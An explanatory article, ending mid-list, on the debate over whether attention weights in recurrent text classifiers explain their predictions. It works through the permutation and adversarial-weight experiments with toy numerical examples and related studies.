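# Permuted and adversarial attention experiments, and the reply that an adversary must be a consistent model

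## Attention in recurrent text classifiers and the claim that it explains predictions

An attention mechanism is a component of a neural network that assigns a weight to each part of the input, usually each word, and passes on a weighted average. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so they can be read as shares of importance. By the late 2010s, researchers in natural language processing often read them this way, colouring the words of a text by weight and presenting the picture as the reason for the model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that reading, mainly on recurrent text classifiers, and rejected it. One of their main reasons was that they could shuffle or replace a trained model's weights and often leave its prediction almost unchanged. Later that year Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that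 no trained model had produced the replacement weights, and proposed their own tests. Much of the disagreement depends on the arithmetic inside one small model.

### The classifier

The classifier takes in a text, such as a film review, and outputs the probability that the review is positive. A table first converts each word into a vector called its embedding, which had 300 numbers in Jain and Wallace's text classifiers. An encoder, here a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory), or BiLSTM, then turns the sequence of embeddings into a sequence of hidden states, one per word position. An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes the text one word at a time. At each position it combines the new embedding with a vector carried over from the previous position, and learned gates control how much of each is kept. One LSTM runs forwards and a second runs backwards. Joining their two vectors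 at position t gives the hidden state hₜ.

Attention comes next. A small scoring network gives each hidden state a number,

eₜ = v · tanh(W hₜ),

where W is a matrix and v a vector, both learned in training. This form of scoring goes by the name of additive attention. A softmax turns the numbers into weights,

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ),

and the weights combine the hidden states into a single vector, c = Σₜ αₜ hₜ. The last layer takes the dot product of c with an output vector θ and squashes the result into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ):

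ŷ = σ(θ · c).

Training adjusts all these parts together, and it rewards only the right label. Nothing in the objective asks for large weights on important words.

### Token scores

A dot product distributes over a sum, so θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ equals Σₜ αₜ(θ · hₜ), and θ · hₜ is a plain number. It is the token score sₜ (a token being a word or punctuation mark), and it measures what the hidden state at position t would contribute if it received all the attention. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, use the same quantity under the name of polarity score. The whole prediction becomes

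ŷ = σ(Σₜ αₜ sₜ).

The formula leaves out the constant, or bias, that an output layer usually adds. This doesn't affect the argument, because the weights sum to 1, so adding a constant to the total is the same as adding it to every token score. A binary classifier of this kind therefore ends by taking a weighted average of the token scores, however large its hidden states are. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that an average review in the IMDb collection of film reviews has 179 tokens.

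Two texts can have the same attention weights and nearly the same prediction even when their token scores are very different. In an invented example, two four-word texts both have the attention distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Text A has token scores (3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9), so the weighted average is 2.10 + 0.28 + 0.31 + 0.29 = 2.98 and the prediction is σ(2.98) = 0.952. Text B has token scores (4, 0, 0, 0), so the weighted average is 2.8 and the prediction is 0.943. Colouring the words by weight would produce the same picture for both texts, with one dark word and three pale ones.

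In text A, every position supports the same class, with scores from 2.8 to 3.1. A weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers it averages, so any attention weighting gives a prediction between σ(2.8) = 0.943 and σ(3.1) = 0.957. In text B, only the dark word supports the prediction, so different weightings can give predictions from 0.5 to 0.982.

Four different words can all score about 3 because the encoder's forward and backward passes can carry one word's influence to every other position. If one word is "brilliant", the hidden state at "and" may also count as strongly positive. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar the hidden states of trained LSTMs are. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state in a text and the mean of them all, so it equals 1 when every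 vector points in the same direction. They found a conicity of 0.69 on IMDb, against 0.08 for randomly directed vectors, and values between 0.43 and 0.77 across all their datasets. These results make cases like text A likely but don't prove that they are common, because the output vector θ could still point in just the direction in which the hidden states differ.

### How weights came to serve as reasons

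Additive attention began in translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced it in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* so that the network would not have to compress a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector. Instead, the network computed new weights over the source for each word it produced. They plotted these weights in a grid of English words against French ones, and the pattern made sense. As the network translated "European Economic Area" into "zone économique européenne", the weight fell mainly on "Area", then "Economic", then "European". They wrote that such plots show which source positions "were considered more important" for each output word. They also stated that each hidden state holds information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around its own position.

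Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues soon made heatmaps of running text in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), shading the words of news articles by the attention weight each received while a model answered questions about the article. They too warned that the vector at each position takes in long-range context through the bidirectional LSTM.

Qualifications like this were often dropped. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", but they made this claim only for models that align their inputs with their outputs, as in translation or summarization. Jain and Wallace quote the sentence as a summary of the common view in the field but leave out the qualification. The omission matters because a sentiment label does not align with any particular word.

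Still, the view was common. Jain and Wallace list papers that claimed attention provides interpretability, including one Wiegreffe co-wrote on predicting medical codes from clinical notes, and they concede in a footnote that one of them had made a similar claim. Such claims have continued since the dispute. For example, *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) adds attention to a bidirectional LSTM and presents the weighted average as an aid to interpretability.

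An explanation, such as a heatmap of attention weights, is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be either one without the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, imagine a system whose reason for forecasting rain is that the god of thunder is angry. Reporting that reason would be faithful but not plausible. Confusing the two can cause harm. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive explanation and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

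Tutek and Šnajder (2020) point out in *Staying True to Your Word* that reading a heatmap as a faithful explanation also requires assuming that αₜ measures how much the input word at position t mattered. In a recurrent model, the weight belongs to the word in its context, and the difference can be large. In the LSTMs that Mohankumar and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews, punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention. It is hard to believe that punctuation itself mattered that much. The weights would make more sense if the hidden state at a full stop held a summary of the preceding sentence, and Mohankumar and colleagues suggest something close to this.

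### Two requirements, two measures and six datasets

Jain and Wallace proposed two testable requirements for faithfulness. If attention explains a prediction, the weights should correlate with other measures of how much each word mattered, and different weights should produce a different prediction. If different weights produce the same prediction, they could equally be called its explanation. Jain and Wallace present both requirements as things one "might expect" of a faithful explanation, which is weaker than a definition, and Wiegreffe and Pinter later objected to how they tested the second.

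Such tests need a way of measuring change. For a change in the model's output, both papers use the total variation distance (TVD) between two output distributions p and q,

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where i runs over the classes. Suppose the probability of "positive" falls from 0.95 to 0.80. The probability of "negative" then rises from 0.05 to 0.20, and the TVD is ½(0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. With two classes, in other words, TVD is simply the change in the predicted probability.

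For the difference between two attention distributions α and β they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD),

JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α‖m) + ½ KL(β‖m), with m = ½(α + β) and KL(α‖m) = Σₜ αₜ ln(αₜ/mₜ).

The distributions (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) differ only in which of the first two words gets the large weight. Their midpoint m is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). The last two positions contribute nothing, and each KL term is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.392 − 0.139 = 0.253, so the JSD is also 0.253. The maximum is ln 2, about 0.693, which two distributions reach only if no word has weight in both. The darkest word in a heatmap can therefore change even when the JSD is little more than a third of its maximum.

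Six English datasets, all with two classes, appear in both papers. The two medical ones come from MIMIC, a database of hospital records.

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Average length (tokens) | Training texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | single sentences | negative / positive | 19 | 6,355 |
| IMDb | film reviews | negative / positive | 179 | 25,000 |
| AG News | news articles | world / business | 36 | 60,000 |
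| 20 Newsgroups | newsgroup posts | baseball / hockey | 115 | 1,426 |
| Diabetes (MIMIC) | discharge summaries | no diabetes code / diabetes code | 1,858 | 7,734 |
| Anemia (MIMIC) | discharge summaries | acute / chronic | 2,188 | 5,098 |

Jain and Wallace also ran tests on tweets about drug reactions, question answering, and natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Wiegreffe and Pinter used only binary classification tasks and left out the tweets because some were no longer available.

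### Do the weights agree with other measures of importance?

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other ways of scoring words. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in one word's input. The cruder leave-one-out method deletes the word, runs the model again and records the TVD between the two outputs. For each text, they ranked the words by attention and by each of the other measures, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Each pair of words scores +1 if the two rankings put it in the same order and −1 if they do not, and τ is the average of these scores.

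On IMDb, the mean τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 for the BiLSTM. Ignoring ties, this means the two measures ranked about 68.5% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The mean τ between attention and leave-one-out scores was lower, about 0.30. Jain and Wallace also replaced the BiLSTM with an averaging encoder, which transforms each embedding separately, so no word can influence another word's hidden state. The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. The averaging encoder had the higher correlation on all six datasets, and the gap was widest on 20 Newsgroups, where τ was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other with the BiLSTM, but about 0.65 with the averaging encoder.

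Some of that gap is built into the arithmetic. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, because they wanted to know how the output responds to a word given the attention that the heatmap shows. In the averaging encoder, word t reaches the output only through its own token score, and its gradient is

σ′ · αₜ · ∂sₜ/∂xₜ,

where xₜ is the word's input and σ′ the slope of the sigmoid, which is the same for every word in the text. The attention weight is itself a factor of the gradient, so a good correlation is what one should expect (and Jain and Wallace did expect it). In the LSTM, word t reaches the output through every hidden state, and the gradient becomes

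σ′ · Σⱼ αⱼ · ∂sⱼ/∂xₜ,

where αₜ is one weight among many. This fits the diagnosis that Jain and Wallace themselves offer: the model computes attention over hidden states that any word may have influenced, and the heatmap then pins the weights back on single words. Theory points the same way. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) analyses a one-layer attention classifier that has no recurrent encoder, and proves that its attention comes to select the tokens more correlated with the labels in the training data. So the poor correlations tell against attention on top of a recurrent encoder, and much less against attention as such.

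A Kendall's τ of 0.37 may understate the agreement, because τ weights every pair of words equally and most words in a 179-word review have little to do with the prediction. The order of those words is close to noise, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace concede this, but reply that the same noise would affect gradients and leave-one-out scores, which on average still agree with each other noticeably better than attention agrees with either. They also acknowledge that attention might match the other measures well on the top few words only.

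Mohankumar and colleagues called τ often misleading for this reason and instead used Pearson's correlation, which takes the sizes of the scores into account and so depends mostly on the few large ones. For an ordinary LSTM on IMDb, they found a correlation of 0.80 between attention and gradients. Both results can be right if attention and gradients agree about the few words that stand out but disagree about the order of the rest. People reading a heatmap look at the dark words, so Pearson's correlation is probably more useful to them, and the τ of 0.37 makes the weights look worse than they are. But even Pearson's correlation is lower on other datasets, at 0.55 on Yelp reviews and 0.43 on Amazon reviews. Jain and Wallace themselves also say that a gradient is not the truth about what a model did.

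Wiegreffe and Pinter called the correlation experiments "convincing" and did not contest them. They disputed the evidence on the other requirement, that changing the attention weights should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace had tested this first by shuffling the attention weights of trained models, and then by searching for the weights that differed most from the originals without changing the output.

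## The permutation experiment: shuffling the weights of a trained model

Jain and Wallace first ran a trained model on a text to get its hidden states, attention weights and prediction. They then kept the hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled the weights among the positions, and computed the prediction again. They measured the total variation distance (TVD) between the new prediction and the original, repeated the shuffle 100 times, and took the median distance for each text. The encoder and the output layer stay the same, so any change in the prediction comes from which hidden state got which weight.

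They then plotted the median change against the largest weight in the original attention distribution. The largest weight matters because shuffling has no effect on equal weights. If each of 100 words has a weight of 0.01, every shuffle produces the same distribution, and a heatmap of the weights doesn't single out any word. Texts are informative when one word has most of the weight, because a reader would take that word as the reason for the prediction. In a review of 179 tokens, a random shuffle has a 178 in 179 chance of moving the largest weight to a different token.

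### Results

For many texts, the median change in the model's output was close to zero when the attention weights were shuffled, even though one weight dominated. Jain and Wallace give the example of a film review whose writer considered walking out or going to sleep. The model gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heatmap makes the word "waste" (from "what a waste of time") look largely responsible for that prediction. Shuffling the weights changed the probability by a median of 0.006.

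The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a discharge summary had a diabetes code, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words indicate the disease with high precision, so the prediction drops when those words lose their weight. Shuffling had less effect on summaries without the code, presumably because no particular word marks the absence of diabetes. If every position scores about the same, moving the weights doesn't change the output. That result is weak evidence against the attention heatmap, since there was no decisive word for it to show.

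Question answering was another exception. In the CNN task, the model reads a news article and fills a gap in a sentence about it with one of the names in the article. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that Jain and Wallace's plots show how hard it is to shuffle these weights without changing the output. They say this is because the task is more open-ended than binary classification, where the output is a single number that many weightings can reproduce.

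Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, measured the same contrast in accuracy. They trained recurrent models with additive attention and shuffled the weights at test time:

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Loss after shuffling (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| SST (sentiment) | 83.4 | 1.7 |
| IMDb (sentiment) | 90.7 | 5.1 |
| Yelp (review rating) | 66.7 | 7.8 |
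| SNLI (natural language inference) | 75.7 | 41.0 |
| CNN (question answering) | 63.4 | 54.8 |

The losses in classification are small but not negligible. On IMDb the error rate rises from 9.3% to 14.4%, so the model misclassifies over 50% more reviews.

The design of the two-text models offers a simple explanation for the contrast. Their classifier receives a weighted average of one text's hidden states, and the other text (the question, or the hypothesis to judge) affects only the weights. Shuffling the weights therefore removes the second text from the computation, whereas a film-review classifier has only one text. After shuffling, the SNLI model is 34.7% accurate, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. The number of possible answers cannot be the main reason for the contrast, because SNLI loses 41 points with only three labels. Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention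 over a single text is really a gate, which scales each hidden state up or down, and that its weights "cannot be interpreted as attention". This account is less simple, and it doesn't explain why moving the weights has so little effect in single-text models.

### The two toy texts under shuffling

The invented texts A and B both have the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so shuffling them only changes which of the four words gets the 0.7. In text A, with token scores (3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9), the original prediction is 0.952. Moving the large weight to the second, third or fourth word gives 0.946, 0.954 or 0.949, all within 0.006 of the original. In text B, with token scores (4, 0, 0, 0), moving the large weight to any other word lowers the weighted average from 2.8 to 0.4 and the prediction from 0.943 to 0.599. Three of the four placements change the prediction by about 0.34, so the median change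 over 100 shuffles would almost certainly be 0.34. Text B is still classified as positive, so a count of wrong answers would not show the change.

The general rule is simple. Over many shuffles, every position gets every weight equally often, so the weighted average of the token scores tends towards their plain average s̄. That is 2.95 in text A, very close to the original 2.98, but only 1.0 in text B. Around this value, the results of individual shuffles have a standard deviation of

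√[ Σₜ(αₜ − 1/T)² · Σₜ(sₜ − s̄)² / (T − 1) ],

where T is the number of positions. The first sum measures how uneven the weights are and the second how uneven the token scores are. The standard deviation is 0.07 for text A and 1.04 for text B, and the whole difference comes from the scores. The rule also fits another of Vashishth and colleagues' results. Replacing the IMDb model's weights with equal ones at test time cost it 6.3 points of accuracy, close to the 5.1 points it lost from shuffling.

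### Why a prediction can stay the same

Text A is stable because its token scores are nearly equal, and a recurrent encoder can cause this by copying one word's influence to every position. Mohankumar and colleagues explain the stability geometrically. If the hidden states all lie in a narrow cone, their weighted average must lie in it too, whatever the weights. When they trained LSTMs to have less similar hidden states, shuffling changed the outputs much more, which is good evidence that similarity is a cause of the stability. When hidden states are this similar, the heatmap is misleading because it highlights one word even though attending to almost any other position would have led to the same prediction, and the evidence may have come from a word with little attention weight.

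A prediction can also be stable because it is already near 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is almost flat. Suppose text C has the same weights as before and token scores of (10, 5, 5, 5). Moving the large weight off the first word lowers the weighted average from 8.5 to 5.5. This is a bigger fall than in text B, but the prediction only drops from 0.9998 to 0.9959, a TVD of 0.004. The heatmap of text C is still fair, since the first word contributes most of the total and its effect is small only when measured as a change in probability.

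Saturation probably accounts for part of the small change in the film review. If the probability rose from 0.01 to 0.016, the weighted average of the token scores rose by about 0.48. Had the probability started at 0.5, the same rise in the average would have changed it by 0.12, about twenty times as much. Jain and Wallace's median of 0.006 therefore makes the weights look less important than they were, though even 0.12 is a modest change for a complete reshuffle.

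When a text contains redundant evidence, a heatmap can be incomplete without being wrong. A review may call a film brilliant, moving and superb, and each word may support the verdict on its own. The large weight can then move from one of these words to another without changing the prediction. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. They would want the model to highlight them all, but accept that other people may be satisfied with one that is sufficient. Redundancy alone is unlikely to explain why predictions stay the same in long texts, though. If only three of 179 tokens carry strong evidence, a shuffle will nearly always put the large weight on one of the other 176.

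The permutation test cannot distinguish these causes because it records only the change in the prediction. The token scores would reveal saturation, and Sun and Lu proposed analysing each token's score together with its attention for this kind of purpose. To separate copying from redundancy, one could delete "brilliant" and run the encoder again. The scores at the other positions would fall if they had depended on information copied from that word, and stay high if the other words provided evidence of their own.

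### What a stable prediction rules out

The prediction's stability under shuffling does refute the claim that the model called the film review negative because "waste", and not some other word, got most of the weight. With the hidden states unchanged, the weight could have gone almost anywhere else with nearly the same result. People who present a heatmap as the reason for a prediction often mean something like that claim, and for many of the texts in these experiments they would be wrong.

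It doesn't follow that "waste" was unimportant. Shuffling doesn't alter the hidden states, including what "waste" contributed to them through the encoder, so the prediction could depend entirely on that word and the test would still find no change. A large change doesn't prove that the heatmap is right either, because the decisive hidden state in text B might get its score from a neighbouring word. Tutek and Šnajder still count such fragility in favour of interpretability, on the grounds that it leaves fewer alternative explanations compatible with the model's decision.

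Training can teach a model to put weight on sensible words even when most of its predictions don't depend on where the weight is, so stable predictions don't show that the trained weights are arbitrary. Vashishth and colleagues took 100 IMDb reviews with their original weights and 100 with shuffled weights, and asked annotators whether the three words with the most weight were relevant to the prediction. The annotators said yes for 84% of the reviews with original weights and 12% of those with shuffled weights, while the share of correct predictions only fell from 91% to 84%.

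### Erasing the largest weight

Shuffling changes all the weights at once, so it cannot show whether a large weight matters more than a small one. Serrano and Smith (2019) tested this in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independent work from about the same time. They used a lenient standard, asking only whether attention ranks the hidden states correctly by their effect on the output, and did not address which words those states represent.

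Their classifiers sorted texts into five or ten classes. Some had a final attention layer over sentences and others had a single attention layer over all the words. Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others so that they again summed to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen other weight. For models with recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith report these percentages of test texts:

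| Dataset | Attention over | Only erasing the largest weight changed the decision | Only erasing the random weight did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | sentences | 8.7 | 1.3 | 89.6 |
| IMDb | sentences | 12.2 | 1.4 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | sentences | 7.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | sentences | 8.9 | 1.9 | 87.7 |
| Yahoo Answers | words | 9.0 | 0.3 | 90.3 |
| IMDb | words | 14.5 | 0.1 | 85.3 |
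| Amazon | words | 7.3 | 0.5 | 91.6 |
| Yelp | words | 8.0 | 0.3 | 91.4 |

The largest weight was more important than a random one on every dataset, which counts in favour of attention. But this comparison is easy to pass. In the notation of the binary classifier, erasing position k changes the weighted average S of the token scores by

αₖ/(1 − αₖ) · (S − sₖ),

so the effect is tiny whenever the weight is tiny. Most words in a long text have very small weights, and erasing one of them at random could hardly change anything. Serrano and Smith themselves call the stronger pattern in the word-level models unsurprising for this reason.

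Serrano and Smith were more surprised by how often neither erasure changed the decision. A model kept its decision on 85% to 92% of texts even without the most heavily weighted sentence or word. They suggest that redundancy is part of the reason, since several sentences of a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. Because a changed decision is a coarse measure, they also compared the full output distributions. Erasing the largest weight nearly always had at least as much effect as erasing the random one, but even when the two weights differed by 0.4, the difference in their effects was often close to zero.

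In a further test, they erased attention weights one after another, starting with the largest, until the decision changed. If attention ranks the hidden states well, this should take few steps. They compared this order with a random one and with one based on gradients, which measure how strongly the probability of the predicted class responds to each attention weight. In a binary classifier, that gradient is the slope of the sigmoid times the token score, so the gradient order in effect ranks positions by what they would contribute and ignores how much attention they get.

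The attention order was often faster than the random order but clearly slower than the gradient order. For every model with an encoder, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. With every order, changing the decision often required erasing a large share of the positions, and for some combinations of model and dataset the median text kept its decision until all or nearly all of them were erased. Text A would behave this way because every position in it supports the same class, so erasing and rescaling can't change the decision while any position remains.

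The encoder made a large difference here as well. Serrano and Smith also trained models whose encoders could see only two neighbouring words on each side, and models with no encoder at all. Decisions changed much sooner in both, and in the models without an encoder, attention ranked positions about as well as gradients did, or better. In word-level models on Amazon reviews, erasing the top word changed 27.3% of decisions without an encoder and 7.9% with a recurrent one. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words across many positions, and suggest that this may partly explain Jain and Wallace's results. They conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance but "by no means a fail-safe indicator", which is a more mixed verdict than Jain and Wallace's title, *Attention is not Explanation*.

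## The adversarial search: the most different weights that keep the prediction

Shuffling tests how a typical rearrangement of the attention weights affects a prediction. Jain and Wallace also tested whether any very different weights would give the same prediction. For each text, they searched for the attention distribution furthest from the original that left the output almost unchanged, and called the result adversarial attention. They kept the hidden states and the output layer fixed, as before. The search runs separately for each text and doesn't change the model's parameters, so the result is a per-instance adversary.

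### The objective

"Almost unchanged" meant a total variation distance (TVD) of at most ε. Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for text classification, which lets the predicted probability change by at most one percentage point when there are two classes. They allowed 0.05 in question answering, where small changes to the probabilities of many possible answers can add up to a large TVD.

The search looks for k candidate distributions α⁽¹⁾, …, α⁽ᵏ⁾ at once. Writing α for the original weights, it maximises

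f = Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + 1/(k(k − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

while keeping every candidate within the limit on TVD. The first sum rewards distance from the original weights, and the second rewards variety among the candidates. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of candidates, so the second part of the formula is half the average divergence between them and can never exceed 0.35. The first part can reach 0.693k, so distance from the original counts for much more.

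A strict limit is awkward for gradient methods. Jain and Wallace therefore replaced it with a penalty and used Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to maximise

f − (500/k) · Σᵢ max(0, TVDᵢ − ε),

where TVDᵢ is the change in the prediction under candidate i. A candidate within the limit pays nothing. With ten candidates, one that overshoots the limit by 0.01 loses 0.5, which is most of what its distance from the original could earn. The paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, but maximising that expression would reward candidates for changing the prediction. It must be a misprint, because every adversarial distribution in the published histograms keeps the prediction within ε.

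At the end, Jain and Wallace discarded any candidate that still broke the limit and recorded the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) among the rest. This maximum is a lower bound because gradient steps don't always find the best solution. A high value proves that very different weights exist, though they may also exist when the value is low if the search missed them.

### What the search found

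For many texts the maximum JSD was close to its ceiling of 0.693, so the original and adversarial weights fell on almost entirely different words. In the film review that contains the phrase "a waste of time", the original heatmap highlights "waste" and the adversarial one highlights "was". The model gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set of weights. Jain and Wallace print eight more pairs of heatmaps, each from a different dataset, and the predictions change by 0.001 to 0.006.

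Jain and Wallace found only a weak tendency for the search to be less successful when a single word had most of the attention. Every dataset had many texts in which one word had a large weight and the search still found very different weights that gave the same prediction.

The diabetes task was again the exception. When the model predicted a diabetes code, the maximum JSD was low, so the weights could not change much without altering the output. It was high for summaries without the code. Wiegreffe and Pinter repeated the search on this task and on SST, and also found highly divergent weights for the diabetes summaries without the code.

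The result also held on other medical texts. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, ran the same search on hospital notes that averaged between about 2,600 and 3,900 tokens per patient. The models predicted outcomes such as readmission within 30 days or death within a year. With all three kinds of encoder, the search found different weights that kept the prediction in a large majority of cases. One was an averaging encoder, so the search can succeed without an encoder that copies information between words.

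The adversarial search can also succeed when the prediction isn't saturated. In one example, the output moved from 0.694 to 0.699, where the sigmoid is steep, so the weighted average of the token scores can have changed by only about 0.02.

Jain and colleagues also tested alternative weights that they obtained without a search. They trained a logistic regression on the words of the notes, which gives each word one coefficient regardless of context. They turned the sizes of these coefficients into attention weights with a softmax and used them in the trained LSTM at test time. The chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for one-year mortality and from 0.86 to 0.81 for a set of 25 diagnoses, but rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for complications of knee surgery. The area under the precision-recall curve, which concentrates on the positive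 cases, fell further, from 0.47 to 0.41 for mortality and from 0.58 to 0.48 for the diagnoses. Overall, the new weights reduced performance somewhat, but much less than one would expect if the model depended closely on its own attention weights.

A high JSD doesn't always mean a different explanation. In one of the question-answering examples, a news article reports that an education minister found a camera pointed at a shop's changing room, and the model has to supply the minister's name. The original weights highlight one mention of the name and the adversarial weights highlight another, two sentences later, so both heatmaps point to the right answer. JSD counts them as completely different because it compares weights by position, not by word.

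Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed that the adversarial examples for question answering all select another occurrence of the correct word, and they were not surprised that this works. But it isn't always harmless. Another example contains the sentences "John travelled to the garden" and "Sandra travelled to the garden" and asks where Sandra is. Moving the weight from one "garden" to the other keeps the answer but changes which sentence the heatmap highlights as the reason for it.

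### Why alternative weights exist

The binary classifier outputs σ(Σₜ αₜsₜ), where sₜ is the token score at position t. An alternative set of weights gives exactly the same prediction if it satisfies two equations:

Σₜ αₜ = 1 and Σₜ αₜsₜ = S,

where S is the original weighted average. A text of T words has T weights, and two equations remove two degrees of freedom (unless all the scores are equal, when they remove only one). That leaves T − 2 free dimensions, or 177 for a film review of 179 words. Allowing the prediction to move by ε adds a little more room.

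*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that moving weight between two positions that supply identical vectors leaves the output of the attention layer unchanged. This is the simplest way to change the weights and keep the prediction. In a binary classifier, the vectors can be quite different and the prediction will still stay the same, as long as their token scores match.

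In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved a stricter result for transformers, which are networks built from many layers of attention. Each attention head in BERT, a widely used transformer, outputs a vector of 64 numbers, and they asked when different weights would leave the whole vector unchanged. Fixing those 64 numbers and the sum of the weights takes up to 65 equations, so the weights for a text of T tokens have at least T − 65 free dimensions, or at least 114 for a text of 179 tokens. If the output were one number instead of 64, the same count would give T − 2.

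Weights must also be non-negative. Brunner and colleagues showed that this never rules out alternatives, because a softmax gives every word a weight above zero, and a small enough step in any free direction keeps all the weights positive. But the step may have to be tiny, since a weight of 0.001 can't fall by more than 0.001. If one word has nearly all the weight, almost the only way to make a large change is to move weight from that word to others in a way that keeps the weighted average the same. So the number of free dimensions guarantees that alternatives exist but is a poor guide to how different they can be.

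### How far the weights can move

The toy texts A and B show how much the result of the search depends on the token scores. Each text has four words with weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so it has two free dimensions.

Text A has token scores (3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9). Moving all the weight to the last word changes the weighted average from 2.98 to 2.9 and the prediction from 0.952 to 0.948, a TVD of 0.004. The JSD between the original and new weights is 0.53. No attention distribution can change this text's prediction by as much as 0.01, so the limit on the prediction change doesn't restrict the search, which could equally have chosen the second or third word.

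In text B the scores are (4, 0, 0, 0), so the prediction is σ(4α₁) and depends only on the first weight. The prediction stays within 0.01 of the original 0.943 only if the first weight is between about 0.66 and 0.75. The most different weights that meet this condition are roughly (0.66, 0.34, 0, 0), and their JSD from the original is only about 0.10. The first word is still the darkest in the heatmap, and only the pale words have changed noticeably.

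Text A stops at 0.53 because its pale words already have some weight. If all the attention moves to a word that originally had weight a, the divergence is

JSD = ln 2 + ½[a ln a − (1 + a) ln(1 + a)],

which is 0.53 for a = 0.1 and 0.689 for a = 0.001. Long texts have many words with very small weights, so they can get close to the ceiling. In fact, a 179-word review with perfectly equal weights could reach 0.676, even though its heatmap singles out no word and there is nothing for an adversary to contradict. A histogram of maximum JSDs therefore overstates the case against heatmaps unless one also looks at how large the biggest weight was, as Jain and Wallace did.

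The formula also helps explain why dominant weights were so easy to change. The larger the biggest weight, the less is left for the other words, and the further the attention can move in JSD. A dominant word's weight is hard to move elsewhere only if its token score is hard to match with other words.

The required average is often easy to match. Suppose it is 2.98, and two words with very small weights have scores of 5 and 1. Giving the first 49.5% of the attention and the second 50.5% produces exactly 2.98, with nothing left for the originally dominant word. This works whenever one lightly weighted word scores above the required average and another scores below it. For a positive prediction, if all the lightly weighted words score below the required average, some weight must stay on the heavily weighted ones. This presumably happens in the positive diabetes cases. A typical discharge summary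 has 1,858 tokens and so 1,856 free dimensions, but these help the search little if only a few words indicate diabetes and those words already have the weight.

Shuffling and searching can therefore disagree. For example, a 179-word review might have two words that score 4 while all the others score 0, with most of the model's attention on one of the two. Nearly every shuffle would move the large weight to a neutral word and change the prediction a lot, but the search only has to find the other high-scoring word. A successful search is weaker evidence than a median change near zero under shuffling, because it proves only that one alternative exists, not how common such alternatives are.

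Saturation also makes the search easier. In text C, with scores of (10, 5, 5, 5) and a prediction of 0.9998, no attention distribution can bring the prediction below σ(5) = 0.993. Every distribution therefore stays within 0.01 of the original prediction, and the maximum JSD is again 0.53 even though the heatmap is fair. In the "waste" review, the prediction of 0.01 may fall to zero or rise to 0.02, so any weights are allowed if they bring the average score below about −3.9. A limit on the weighted average instead of the probability would have been equally strict for confident and uncertain predictions.

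Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and reading what remains, which they call effective attention. They designed it for the output vector of a transformer head. Applied to the single score of a binary classifier, the same calculation gives

effective weight of word t = S · sₜ / Σⱼ sⱼ²,

so the effective weights are just the token scores multiplied by a constant. They are about (0.26, 0.24, 0.27, 0.25) for text A, where no word stands out, and (0.7, 0, 0, 0) for text B, where one clearly does. (They need not sum to 1.) This is a more honest picture of the two texts than their identical heatmaps, but the original attention weights have almost disappeared from it. They enter only through S. Anyone who wants to know which positions could have supported a prediction may as well look at the token scores directly.

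### From equivalent weights to "not explanation"

Jain and Wallace's argument from these results can be set out in five steps.

1. To offer a heatmap as an explanation is to claim that the model made its prediction because it attended to the dark words.
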